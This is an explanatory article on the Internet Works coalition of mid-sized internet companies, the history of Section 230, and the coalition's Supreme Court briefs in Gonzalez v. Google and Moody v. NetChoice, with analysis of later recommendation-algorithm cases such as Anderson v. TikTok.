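# The Internet Works coalition, its defense of Section 230, and its brief in Gonzalez v. Google

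## Section 230 and the founding of Internet Works

Internet Works is an American trade association of mostly mid-sized internet companies, whose members have included Reddit, Pinterest, Etsy and Yelp. Sixteen organizations founded it as an informal coalition in December 2020 to defend Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. That 1996 federal law shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The group has since filed a Supreme Court brief on the law in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) and lobbied Congress and several state legislatures.

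Congress passed Section 230 largely to stop courts from punishing services that took material down, though critics now often describe it as a license for websites to leave harmful material up.

### The problem Congress was solving

Under American defamation law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for a libel it prints, much as the writer is. A distributor such as a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material it sold was defamatory. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether an online service was a publisher or a distributor.

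A federal court in New York gave the first answer in *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991). CompuServe, a subscription service, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A competitor of Rumorville sued over statements in it. The judge compared CompuServe to a library or bookstore, found no evidence that it knew of the statements, and ruled in its favor. Hanley, in *The Case for Rethinking Section 230 and Bloated Tech Monopolies*, stresses how much the ruling depended on CompuServe's hands-off approach, since the company reviewed nothing and so lacked the knowledge that could have made it liable.

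Prodigy, a rival service, sold itself to families and behaved differently. It issued content guidelines, ran software that screened posts for offensive words, and gave volunteer "board leaders" the power to delete messages. In 1994 an anonymous user of its Money Talk bulletin board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud over a stock offering. The firm sued, and in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) a New York trial court held that Prodigy's efforts at control made it a publisher, answerable for the post. (The brokerage's leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

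Neither ruling bound courts elsewhere, but company lawyers could infer from the two that a service was safe if it reviewed nothing, and that removing some bad posts made it responsible for all the ones it missed. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, drafted an amendment to remove that penalty, and Congress enacted it as part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996. The report accompanying the final bill listed overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the amendment's specific purposes.

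### The text

Most of Section 230's effect comes from two short clauses. The Ash Center's *Sunset and Renew*, an essay in favor of replacing the law, calls the first, Section 230(c)(1), "the 26 words that made the Internet". Under this clause, no "provider or user of an interactive computer service shall be treated as the ..." of information from "another information content provider". An interactive computer service is almost anything that lets many people reach a server, including a social network, a shop with customer reviews, an internet provider, or a library's terminals. The clause also covers users, so a person who forwards someone else's email can invoke it.

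Section 230(c)(2) protects a service from liability for "any action voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even where the Constitution protects the material. A companion provision covers those who supply filtering tools. Inserra (2026), in *The Future of Online Expression and Innovation Depends on Robust Section 230*, a defense of the law from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents (c)(1) and (c)(2) as one bargain in which sites may host what users say without being liable for all of it, and may still remove what they or their users dislike. In practice the two provisions overlap. Many courts have dismissed suits over deleted posts under (c)(1), reasoning that deciding what to take down is also a publisher's decision. Under (c)(1), the service does not have to prove good faith.

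The statute limits this protection by defining an "information content provider" as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A service can itself meet that definition, and it loses protection for unlawful material it helps to create. A newspaper's website, for example, is protected for its readers' comments but not for its own articles. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a flat-sharing site had helped to develop discriminatory listings by making users answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children. Later disputes over recommendation algorithms, the software that selects and orders posts for each user, have largely been about how much a service must do before "in part" applies.

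Congress also wrote exceptions into Section 230. The law does not affect federal criminal law, so the Justice Department can prosecute a website as it could anyone else. It also does not affect communications privacy law or intellectual property law, which is why copyright complaints follow a separate notice-and-takedown system. States may enforce laws consistent with Section 230, but it bars suits under state laws that conflict with it. In 2018, Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims through a law known as FOSTA.

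### *Zeran* and the broad reading

The words "publisher or speaker" in Section 230 left open whether the law also protected websites from liability as distributors. *Stratton Oakmont* had treated Prodigy as a publisher, while *Cubby* had treated CompuServe as a distributor. If Section 230 abolished only publisher liability, a website could still be held liable for posts once someone complained about them.

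*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) closed the gap in the websites' favor. Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts mocking the attack, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number as the contact. Zeran, who had nothing to do with them, received many abusive calls and death threats. He complained repeatedly to the company, which removed the first advertisement. Others appeared, and he sued the company for acting too slowly. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him. It held that distributor liability is a type of publisher liability, so (c)(1) bars both. It extended the bar to any suit over a publisher's traditional decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter content. The court also reasoned that if notice created liability, a service facing huge numbers of complaints would find it safest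 to delete whatever anyone objected to, and anyone could silence a speaker by complaining.

Most federal appeals courts followed *Zeran*, though the Seventh Circuit voiced doubts. The strongest textual objection came from Justice Clarence Thomas in October 2020, two months before Internet Works began. He pointed out that elsewhere in the same act Congress had imposed liability for knowingly displaying certain material, which makes it odd to read Section 230 as silently abolishing liability based on knowledge. Reason's *Ending Section 230 Would Kill the Internet as We Know It* quotes Representative Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the law, blaming decades of judicial opinions for the "near complete immunity shield." Stanger, in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, calls the result a "blanket liability shield" and argues for repeal.

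Internet Works rejects the word "blanket" as a description of Section 230's protection. *Who We Are*, a page on the group's website, argues that the protection is conditional and that companies therefore must remove some harmful material, such as spam and obscenity. The protection does have limits, but this argument is poor support for that conclusion because nothing in Section 230 requires a site to delete spam. The law's exceptions and its definition of a content provider are better evidence.

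*Zeran* also left a procedural benefit, which defenders of Section 230 value as much as the law's scope. Courts that spoke of "immunity" often dismissed cases before the costly exchange of documents and testimony. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230*, a series on the technology blog Techdirt, treat early dismissal as the law's main benefit. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened that benefit by ruling that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give immunity from suit, which would protect a defendant from having to litigate at all.

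### December 2020

When the coalition formed, both the outgoing and incoming presidents opposed Section 230. President Trump, who accused the large platforms of political bias, had told the Federal Communications Commission and the Justice Department to look for ways to weaken the law. Insurance Journal's *Tech Firms Form Coalition to Defend Internet Liability Shield Law* (2020) reported that month that he was also threatening to veto the annual defense bill because it did not repeal Section 230. Trump did veto the bill, and Congress overrode the veto without changing Section 230. Joe Biden had said in January 2020 that Congress should revoke the law, but his complaint was that platforms left too many falsehoods up.

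The sixteen founders had little in common as businesses:

- Reddit, Pinterest, Nextdoor and Snap ran social networks or messaging.
- eBay and Etsy ran marketplaces, and Tripadvisor and Glassdoor published reviews of hotels and employers.
- Medium, Vimeo, Patreon and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, gave writers, filmmakers and other creators somewhere to publish or earn money.
- Dropbox stored files, GoDaddy sold domain names and hosting, and Cloudflare protected and sped up other people's websites.
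- The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates Wikipedia, was the one founder that was not a company.

The founders' announcement, carried in SalesTechStar's *Internet Leaders Launch "Internet Works"*, warned Congress that "blunt changes" could have unintended effects, including less competition and weaker content moderation (services' decisions to remove, restrict or rank what users post). The founders were open to some reform, but asked for a "unified, comprehensive approach" instead of piecemeal bills, a careful bipartisan review, and policies that would strengthen their ability to set and enforce rules on their own sites.

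That openness made some of the law's defenders uneasy. Techdirt's *Coalition Of Internet Companies Who Are Decidedly Not 'Big Tech' Raise Their Voices* acknowledged the worry that the group was preparing to give in, and concluded that Internet Works probably had to profess interest in reform to be included in the discussion.

Techdirt also gives the fullest explanation of why these firms wanted their own coalition. Many of them had previously relied on the Internet Association, a Washington trade group that also represented Google and Facebook. A membership list that Beckerman (2016), then its president, gave to a House committee includes seven of the sixteen future founders: Dropbox, eBay, Etsy, Pinterest, Reddit, Snap (listed as Snapchat) and Tripadvisor. It also includes IAC, which then owned Vimeo. The association defended Section 230, and in Senate testimony it credited the law with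 letting its members act against harmful activity when they found it. But by Techdirt's account, Facebook gave in on FOSTA and pressed the association into supporting the bill, which let Congress claim that "tech" supported it. Some smaller members were furious and believed Facebook had sacrificed them to protect its own market position.

The account rests partly on private conversations, and Techdirt is a committed defender of Section 230, so the charge about Facebook's motive deserves some caution. The divergence is easier to establish. In October 2020 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate committee that Congress should update the law. The founders feared that Facebook could afford a revision that they could not, and this argument became the center of their lobbying. Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, complained of "a real myopia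 among legislators" who thought only of Facebook and Google.

The group calls its members "mid-sized," a relative term. Snap and eBay were each worth tens of billions of dollars when they joined, which made them much smaller than Google but far larger than a hobbyist's message board.

At first the coalition had no office or staff of its own. Franklin Square Group's *Lobbying Registration* (2020), filed that December, gives the Washington lobbying firm's own address as the coalition's. It lists seven lobbyists, all former government staff and drawn from both parties, including Josh Ackil, whom the launch announcement introduced as the coalition's spokesperson. It also names twelve organizations that each gave more than $5,000 a quarter and took part in the work. These were all the founders except Automattic, Glassdoor, Snap and the Wikimedia Foundation. According to ProPublica, the firm had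 lobbied for the Internet Association until April 2017.

### From coalition to trade association

The Internet Association closed by the end of 2021, only a year after the new group launched. It had hired Dane Snowden, an executive from the cable industry's trade group, to take over from an interim chief in February 2021, as Next TV's *Dane Snowden Named Internet Association President* reported. Axios attributes the closure to diverging interests between the largest firms and the rest over competition policy, which had become a prominent issue in Washington.

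In February 2024 Internet Works took on part of the vacant role by incorporating as a 501(c)(6), the section of the tax code for nonprofit business associations. It then had 18 members, including Discord, Expedia, Indeed and Yelp, which had joined since the launch. The officers came from member companies: Laura Bisesto of Nextdoor was chair, Matt Jensen of Indeed vice chair, Caitlin Brosseau of Tripadvisor treasurer and Erika Barros of Vimeo secretary. Franklin Square Group continued to handle federal lobbying.

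Bisesto told Axios that the group made the change because state legislatures were writing their own rules for online content and its members lacked "huge lobbying teams" to follow all fifty. The group had already been working in California since 2022, and Internet Works' *New York* dates its efforts in that state from 2024, with Minnesota following. By 2026 it also had a lobbyist in Virginia, according to VPAP's *Internet Works*, an entry in a public database of lobbying in the state. It had also taken up issues beyond liability for users' posts. CalMatters' *internetworks*, a record of its work in Sacramento, lists its opposition to bills on customer-service chatbots and surveillance pricing.

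The association hired its first executive director, Peter Chandler, later in 2024. In RealClearPolicy's *Looking Ahead on Tech Policy* (2024), Chandler said it had 20 members that September. He appears to be the lobbyist profiled in TechNet's *Peter Chandler*, who worked for another technology trade group after serving as chief of staff to Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat on the House committee that handles Section 230. Michael Cheah, Vimeo's general counsel until early 2023, is a legal adviser to the group. He has litigated numerous Section 230 cases, according to the Center for Assurance Research and Engineering's *Michael A. Cheah*.

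In January 2025 the association hired another outside firm, Lot Sixteen. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) describes the client as a coalition of "over 20 diverse technology companies" and, unlike the 2020 form, names none of them as funders. One of the firm's lobbyists, Daniel Black, is also a former chief of staff to Dingell. Lot Sixteen (2026) reported $50,000 in fees from the association for April to June. By comparison, Meta, Facebook's parent, spent more than $20 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

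Chandler still led the group's own lobbying in mid-2026 and is the only in-house lobbyist named in Internet Works' *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Chandler signed that July. The report lists Section 230 as the first issue, followed by child safety, app stores, artificial intelligence and data privacy. A separate page on trade covers European platform rules and digital services taxes.

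## The brief in Gonzalez v. Google

Internet Works was still an informal coalition when it filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case) in *Gonzalez v. Google* in January 2023. The Supreme Court had never interpreted Section 230(c)(1), and the case concerned recommendation algorithms, which many of the coalition's members also used.

### From the Paris attacks to the Supreme Court

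In November 2015, three gunmen from the Islamic State (ISIS) fired into diners at La Belle Équipe, a bistro in Paris. They killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American studying in the city. Her family sued Google, which owns YouTube, under the Antiterrorism Act. That law lets Americans injured by international terrorism claim triple damages, and in 2016 Congress extended liability to anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance."

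*Brief for Petitioners*, by the family's lawyers (Schnapper, Tolchin and Altman, 2023), says the complaint alleged that YouTube had let ISIS post hundreds of recruiting videos and reviewed accounts only when other users reported them. The complaint also alleged that YouTube had recommended ISIS videos to people whose characteristics suggested that they would be interested. The US government's brief, *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae in Support of Vacatur* (Fletcher, Granston and colleagues), adds that the family accused Google of sharing advertising revenue with ISIS-affiliated users. It also notes that their complaint included a screenshot of YouTube's "Up next" sidebar, whose videos play automatically when the current one ends.

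A federal trial court dismissed the suit. It held that Section 230 covered the recommendations because ISIS, not YouTube, had made the videos. The revenue-sharing claim fell outside Section 230, but the court found that the family had not plausibly alleged a violation of the Antiterrorism Act.

Two appellate rulings from 2019 formed the legal background to the appeal. In *Force v. Facebook*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New York, held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations in a similar suit, over a long dissent by Chief Judge Katzmann. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a website that had emailed a user, who later died, about a new reply to a question on where to buy heroin in Jacksonville, Florida.

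The Ninth Circuit ruled for Google in June 2021, and each of the three judges wrote an opinion. According to a summary of *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC*, the majority found that YouTube's algorithms treated ISIS's videos like anyone else's and had not materially contributed to what made them unlawful. Judge Christen, writing for the majority, compared the system to a search engine, though a more sophisticated one. Judge Berzon joined her only because *Dyroff* was binding. Judge Gould dissented in part. He agreed that Section 230 protected YouTube for carrying ISIS's videos, but he thought it did not protect YouTube for steering them toward "those already determined to be most susceptible to the ISIS cause."

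The full court declined to rehear the case. In October 2022 the Supreme Court agreed to decide when Section 230(c)(1) applies to recommendations of content that users or other third parties supply. It also took a companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, about what counts as aiding terrorism.

### The family's theory

To use Section 230(c)(1), a defendant must show that it provides an interactive computer service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. The Gonzalez family argued that a defense of recommendations could fail on any of these points.

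The family's main argument was about the word "publisher." Lower courts had read it in the everyday sense of a company whose business is publishing, and then protected most things such a company might do, including promotion. The family read it as a term from defamation law, where to publish a statement is to communicate it to anyone other than its target. On that reading, Section 230 bars a claim when the harm comes from the content of third-party material that the site passed on, and telling someone that the material exists or urging them to look at it is a separate act.

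Schnapper and colleagues used the *Dyroff* email as their example. They argued that by sending the email, the website did not publish the reply about heroin, because the email did not contain it. The invitation to read the reply was the website's own speech. They added that book clubs and reviewers often recommend books, in the everyday sense of the word, without becoming their publishers.

The family also argued that sites themselves supply some of the information in a recommendation. This is easy to accept for a label such as "trending" or "you might like." They extended it to the web address behind each YouTube thumbnail, arguing that YouTube's servers generate that address. A general search engine mostly passes on addresses that other websites created, so this theory would have had little effect on Google's search business.

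The plaintiffs' remaining argument relied on the statute's definition of an interactive computer service, which refers to giving users access to a "server." They argued that a server responds to requests, so a site that sends people material they have not asked for falls outside Section 230.

The argument about publishing is the strongest of the three, partly because the family conceded a good deal. They accepted that if a site selects harmful material and sends it to users, a claim over that material still treats the site as its publisher. They also accepted that losing Section 230's protection does not by itself make a site liable, because a plaintiff must still show that the recommendation broke some law. At common law, recommending a defamatory book was not a tort. They argued that their own case was unusual because the Antiterrorism Act forbids assistance itself, and that recommending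 ISIS's videos assisted ISIS.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that joined a brief supporting Google, accused the Gonzalez family of relying on "two mutually incompatible theories," one in their petition to the Court and another in their main brief. That is a fair criticism of how the family litigated the case, but it does not show that the later theory was wrong.

### The government's narrower theory

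The government agreed with the family that Section 230 did not cover YouTube's recommendations, but it rejected much of their reasoning. It argued that the law fully protects YouTube from liability for hosting ISIS's videos and failing to remove them, even if YouTube knew what they were. It disagreed on this point with Justice Thomas, who had suggested that Section 230 might allow liability based on knowledge. The government also agreed with the Ninth Circuit that recommending a video does not make YouTube one of its creators.

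The coalition rejected the family's arguments about web addresses and servers. It argued that a site cannot lose its protection by creating links, because doing so is an inherent part of running a website. It also argued that a person who opens YouTube's website or app has already gained access to its server, whether or not they asked for a particular video.

The government argued that a recommendation carries a message from YouTube. If YouTube placed the words "You should watch this" beside an ISIS video, those words would be YouTube's, and Section 230 protects only information that someone else provided. In the government's view, the "Up next" sidebar implies much the same thing without words, because it shows that YouTube thinks this user will like that video.

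Section 230 would not shield an unrelated person who recommended ISIS's YouTube videos, or YouTube if it recommended an ISIS video hosted on a different site. The government saw no reason why YouTube should gain protection for the same act just because it also hosted the video.

The government then limited its theory in three ways:

- A site would keep its protection for hosting a video even if it had also recommended that video.
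- In judging the recommendation, a court would have to ignore the fact that the video was on the site's own platform.
- An algorithm that treated all content alike would not earn protection under Section 230, but its even-handedness could still help the site defend itself under the Antiterrorism Act or another law.

The government expected the family's claims to face obstacles even without Section 230. It asked the Supreme Court to set aside the Ninth Circuit's judgment and send the case back so the lower court could decide whether recommending the videos was unlawful.

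Some of the government's examples were closer to the business of coalition members such as Etsy, Tripadvisor and Glassdoor than the terrorism claims in the case were. The government said that Section 230 should not block a suit against an online marketplace over a defective product, or a claim that a review site had manipulated reviews to extort businesses.

### The coalition's argument

Eight companies signed the brief with Internet Works, according to the docket in Certpool's *Reynaldo Gonzalez, et al. v. Google LLC*. Etsy, Glassdoor, Pinterest, Tripadvisor and Vimeo were founders of the coalition. The others were Roblox, a games platform; Scribd, a library of documents and e-books; and Skillshare, which offers online classes. Their lawyer was John F. Bash.

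NetChoice's *Summaries of Amicus Briefs in support of Google in Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) outlines the coalition's argument along with those of the other 46 briefs it counted for Google. NetChoice, a trade association, also filed a brief supporting Google, so its account is sympathetic.

Like the family, the coalition started from the common law of defamation, but it argued that the family had distorted that law. At common law, transmitting a statement to even one person is publication. A site that selects a post for one user and shows it to them has therefore published the post, even if other users see something else.

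The coalition then argued that every act of publication could be said to carry an implicit recommendation, just as a personalized display does. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter, for instance, implies that the letter is worth reading. The coalition therefore saw no reason to think that Congress, in borrowing from the common law, considered recommending to be outside a publisher's role. It concluded that holding a site liable for arranging and displaying users' posts to each person treats the site as the publisher of those posts, which Section 230(c)(1) forbids.

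The brief is legal argument up to this point, and its first step is sound. The family and the government both accepted that communicating a statement to one person publishes it, so the dispute is over the implicit recommendation.

The coalition has the stronger argument in that dispute when the message is only implied. Wyden and Cox, who wrote Section 230, gave an example in their own brief, which NetChoice also summarizes. Whenever a site's moderators missed a harmful post, the government's reasoning would let a plaintiff claim that the site had implied users would like to see it. Section 230 would then not protect the site in the situation it was written for.

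The argument is less convincing for explicit recommendations. A site that writes "You should watch this" has added its own words, and the common law of publication does not make them someone else's. The American Civil Liberties Union, which also supported Google, was more careful. In the headings of its *Gonzalez v. Google SCOTUS Amicus Brief*, it concedes that some recommendations are the platform's own content, but maintains that Section 230 still applies when the real complaint is about what a third party posted.

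### The coalition's predictions

In much of the rest of the brief, the coalition predicted what would happen if the family won. Google had warned of similar damage in its own brief. According to Project DISCO (2023), a trade-group blog on Google's side, Google argued that the internet could not work as it does now if websites and their users had to answer as publishers for everything they passed on. The coalition put more emphasis on companies other than Google. Gizmodo's *Craigslist Calls Itself a “Publisher” that Depends on 230* quotes its claim that the harm would reach beyond a "handful of large social media platforms" and "disrupt the basic operation of the entire internet."

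The coalition's prediction that small platforms would go out of business depends mainly on the cost of litigation. The family answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove their claims, but as the Wikimedia Foundation pointed out in a separate brief, that is little help to a company that cannot afford to defend itself until the claims fail. The concern is reasonable, but the number of sites that would close depends on how many people sued and how quickly judges dismissed the suits, which nobody could know in advance.

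The brief also predicted that minors would find sexually explicit material more easily, because sites would have to treat all legal content neutrally. This is the weakest of its predictions, because Section 230(c)(2) separately protects sites that restrict such material in good faith, and neither the family nor the government had asked the Court to narrow that clause. The government had also argued that Section 230(c)(1) protection doesn't depend on neutrality, so under its theory a site would gain no protection by no longer ranking content.

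The coalition also warned, in a passage that Gizmodo quotes, that people who merely use a website could be liable for what others had posted. This warning has a firmer basis in the statute's text, because Section 230(c)(1) protects any "provider or user". If a site loses protection for recommending a post, a person who shares the post could lose it too. But the warning overstates that person's liability. Under the government's theory, they could be liable only for their own recommendation, not for the post, and only if a law made the recommendation unlawful.

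Finally, the coalition asked the Court to rule only on the question presented, since a broader opinion could upset settled expectations. This was sensible advice from companies that ran marketplaces and review sites, given what the government had said about both. The coalition also warned against departing from 27 years of precedent, but 27 years was the age of Section 230. *Force* and *Dyroff*, the rulings on recommendations that framed the case, were less than four years old.

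Meta gave the Court a different reason for caution, noting that the family had never alleged that the Paris attackers saw ISIS videos because YouTube recommended them.

### A defamatory review under the three readings

Suppose someone posts a false review on a travel site, accusing the owner of a small hotel of stealing from guests. The site's software predicts that another user, who has been reading about the same town, will be interested, and places the review at the top of that user's personalized home page. The user books a room elsewhere. The owner can sue the reviewer under any reading of Section 230, but it is less clear whether the owner can also sue the site.

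Under the family's main argument, Section 230 protects the site for showing the review, because a claim over the false accusation treats the site as its publisher. It does not protect anything the site added, such as a "recommended for you" label, but the owner would gain little from this because the label contains nothing false about the hotel and recommending a defamatory work was not a tort. Under the family's argument about servers, however, the site would lose its protection for the review itself. The user opened a home page and did not ask for reviews of this hotel, so the site was not acting as a server when it displayed one.

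On the government's reading, Section 230 protects the site for hosting the review and for leaving it up after the owner complains. It does not protect the site's placement of the review, because the placement conveys the site's own message that this user will find the review interesting. A court would treat that message as if the site had pointed to a review on someone else's website. The owner would probably still lose, because the message is not a false statement about the hotel. But the site would have to defend itself under defamation law, which could take longer and cost more than getting the case dismissed under Section 230. If the site had moved the review up to extort money from the hotel, the government would not let it use Section 230 at all.

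The coalition argues that Section 230 bars claims over both the review and its placement, because choosing the review, ranking it first and showing it to one person are all parts of publishing it. The site could be liable only for false statements it wrote or helped write, such as an invented headline above the review.

A jobs site that prominently displayed a false review of an employer would be in the same position. The choice of reading matters more when a law forbids assistance, as the Antiterrorism Act does, because the recommendation alone might then be unlawful.

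### Members that filed separately

Several companies with ties to the coalition filed their own briefs. Reddit, a founding member, filed jointly with some of its volunteer moderators and focused on Section 230's protection for users. On Reddit, users vote posts up or down and moderators enforce each community's rules, so people who do not work for the company do much of the recommending. Some moderators had already used Section 230 to get out of lawsuits quickly and cheaply.

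Yelp, a member by 2024, was an unlikely ally for Google because the two compete in local search and Yelp publicly supported antitrust actions against Google. In its brief, Yelp described recommending reviews as a way to deal with fraud. It cited estimates that 15 to 30 percent of online reviews are fake, and explained that its software decides which ones are reliable enough to recommend. Search Engine Land quotes Yelp's warning that, if it had to display everything, business owners "could submit hundreds of positive reviews for their own business." Yelp also had a more direct interest in the case because the government had criticized *Levitt v. Yelp*, a 2011 ruling that used Section 230 to protect the company from claims that it manipulated reviews to extort businesses.

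Automattic, another founder, wrote mainly as a host of controversial speech. It argued that Section 230 lets a company much smaller than Google keep dissenting or critical posts online when someone threatens to sue. It expected that a ruling for the family would lead to lawsuits under as many as fifty different state laws. It also feared that plaintiffs would win orders in countries with weaker protection for speech and then ask American courts to enforce them.

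## The ruling, and what courts have said about recommendations since

The Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez* on February 21, 2023, and decided it three months later without interpreting Section 230. That left lower courts to determine whether the law covers recommendations. In most of the leading cases since then, they have agreed with the coalition that recommending a post is part of publishing it. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court disagreed, relying on a First Amendment ruling whose central point the coalition had argued for.

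### The argument

The justices spent much of the hearing looking for a workable line between recommending content and displaying it. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) reproduces the official record. Justice Thomas had earlier criticized the broad reading of Section 230, but he pressed the family's lawyer, Eric Schnapper, on the fact that YouTube suggests ISIS videos in the same way as videos about cooking pilaf. Schnapper agreed that the algorithm was the same, but answered that nothing in the statute makes neutrality the test. Justice Alito asked whether YouTube was publishing whenever it arranged its thumbnails in any way other than at random, and told Schnapper, "I don't know where you're drawing the line."

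When Justice Kagan asked about search engines, Schnapper conceded that even they could be liable for how they rank results. Kagan did not see why the technology industry should escape costs that other industries bear, but she doubted that the Court should be the one to change the rule, since its members were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet." The government's lawyer, Malcolm Stewart, wanted to separate a site's liability for content from its liability for its own choices about that content. Kagan replied that no site can present content without making such choices.

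Justice Kavanaugh objected to the family's reading because Section 230's definitions cover providers of software that picks, chooses or organizes content. If a site lost its protection by doing those things, he said, the statute would "defeat itself." Schnapper replied that this part of the definition was about companies that supply software to customers, as CompuServe and Prodigy did by mailing disks, and that YouTube was not one of them. Kavanaugh also said the Court had to take seriously the many amicus briefs predicting economic harm, though he did not name any in that exchange.

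Justice Barrett raised a concern close to the coalition's warning about ordinary users when she asked whether someone who retweeted an ISIS video would lose Section 230's protection. Schnapper said the retweet would be new content, and that a person does not become a "user" under the statute just by going on Twitter. His answer supported the coalition's warning better than the government's brief had, because it meant people could be liable for passing on someone else's words, not only for recommending them.

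Justice Gorsuch assumed that Section 230 protects "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content," but suggested that it does not protect the output of artificial intelligence that "generates poetry" or polemics, because this goes beyond selection. The Ninth Circuit had protected "neutral tools," and Gorsuch wondered whether that test was mistaken, since a neutral tool can now create content. He asked whether the Court could send the case back on that ground. Schnapper said that this was not his theory but that he saw nothing wrong with it. Gorsuch was testing an idea, and he left open whether YouTube's "Up next" sidebar was selection or creation.

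### How *Taamneh* decided *Gonzalez*

*Twitter v. Taamneh*, argued the next day, arose from an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub that killed 39 people on New Year's Day 2017. A victim's relatives sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the same provision on aiding terrorism the Gonzalez family had used. The Ninth Circuit had let their claim go forward without ruling on Section 230.

On May 18 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. Justice Thomas explained that to aid and abet an attack, a defendant must consciously and culpably take part in it. The relatives had alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their services and did too little to stop it, but not that the companies gave ISIS any special help. Thomas treated the recommendation algorithms, which matched all kinds of content with whoever was likely to view it, as part of the services' general infrastructure.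 He compared the companies to phone providers, which do not aid a drug deal just because the dealers arrange it by phone.

In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), an unsigned, three-page opinion, the Supreme Court noted that the family had conceded that its allegations of aiding terrorism were "materially identical" to those in *Taamneh*. The family had also not challenged the Ninth Circuit's rejection of its claims about shared advertising revenue. The Court therefore declined to apply Section 230 to a complaint that seemed to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief." It vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and told that court to reconsider the complaint in light of *Taamneh*. *Antitrust and Section 230*, a note by the law firm Proskauer, observed that the Court had "entirely skirted" the question that had led people to watch the case.

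Internet Works had asked for a narrow ruling that recommending is part of publishing, but the Court did not decide that question. The result still suited the coalition in the short term, because *Force* and *Dyroff*, the two 2019 rulings that protected recommendations, continued to bind the lower courts in their circuits.

Twitter had proposed in its *Gonzalez* brief that the Court settle the terrorism claim first and leave Section 230 alone if that claim failed, and the Court did so. This does not show that the brief persuaded anyone, because Barrett had asked Schnapper whether losing *Taamneh* would end his case too, and the Court cited no amicus brief in its opinion.

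### The coalition's brief in *Moody v. NetChoice*

The coalition returned to the Supreme Court in December 2023, this time over the First Amendment. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing political speech. Texas barred them from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint, and Florida restricted moderation of political candidates and news organizations. NetChoice and another trade association sued. One federal appeals court blocked most of Florida's law, and another upheld Texas's.

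Internet Works filed a brief jointly with Glassdoor, Indeed, Mozilla, Nextdoor, Pinterest, Tripadvisor, Tumblr and Vimeo. They argued that a site's decisions about what to remove and promote express what the site is for. A Reddit forum about cats, for example, requires posts to be about cats. Nextdoor confines national politics to groups that people choose to join, because it wants neighbors to get along. The coalition made the same argument about curation, or how a site arranges posts, saying that Pinterest's feed, which is different for each user, "necessarily conveys the message 'this is what we think you'll like.'"

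The coalition also had evidence that the laws would reach beyond the largest companies. Volunteer moderators had ejected a user from Reddit's Star Trek forum after he called a teenage character a "soy boy," and he sued Reddit under the Texas law. The brief also argued that smaller sites attract users partly by having different rules from Facebook's, so laws that made every site moderate alike would favor the site that already had the biggest audience.

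The Court ruled in July 2024. The coalition had asked it to uphold the decision against Florida and reverse the one for Texas, but the Court vacated both because neither appeals court had properly considered all the services and functions the laws covered. The majority still agreed with the coalition on the main principle. Justice Kagan wrote that when platforms use their own standards to decide what a feed shows and in what order, "they are making expressive choices." The majority did not decide whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to users' behavior, as Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, pointed out in a separate opinion.

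### *Anderson v. TikTok*

Eight weeks later the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, applied *Moody* to Section 230. TikTok had shown a ten-year-old girl, Nylah Anderson, videos of a "Blackout Challenge" in which people choked themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died, and her mother sued. The trial court dismissed the case under Section 230.

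The Third Circuit revived much of the suit. It reasoned that if a platform's arrangement of other people's posts is its own expressive activity under *Moody*, then TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, not information from someone else. The court therefore held that Section 230 did not bar a claim over them. It limited the ruling to videos TikTok had promoted unasked, and said the result might be different if the girl had found them by searching.

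This reasoning has two weaknesses. TikTok chose videos partly from a user's age and past behavior, which is close to the kind of feed that *Moody* left open. The Third Circuit also assumed that whatever counts as a platform's speech under the First Amendment must count as its own "information" under Section 230, but *Moody* concerned whether a state may override an editor's choices, not who provides the material the editor chose.

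Judge Ryan Nelson, concurring in the Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), wrote that Section 230 should not protect personalized recommendation algorithms. But he acknowledged that the First Amendment question is separate from the Section 230 question, and that neither his court nor the Supreme Court had reconciled the two.

### Do the coalition's positions conflict?

*Anderson* used an argument like the coalition's own against it. In January 2023, Internet Works had told the Supreme Court that selecting a post for one user is just part of publishing someone else's words. By December, it was telling the same court that the selection carries the site's own message: "This is what we think you'll like." The government had said YouTube's sidebar implies almost exactly that.

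The two briefs are consistent on the facts. In the first, the coalition had already argued that all publication could be said to carry an implicit recommendation. But together they raise a legal difficulty, because a site that says its feed is its own speech must explain why the feed is not also its own information.

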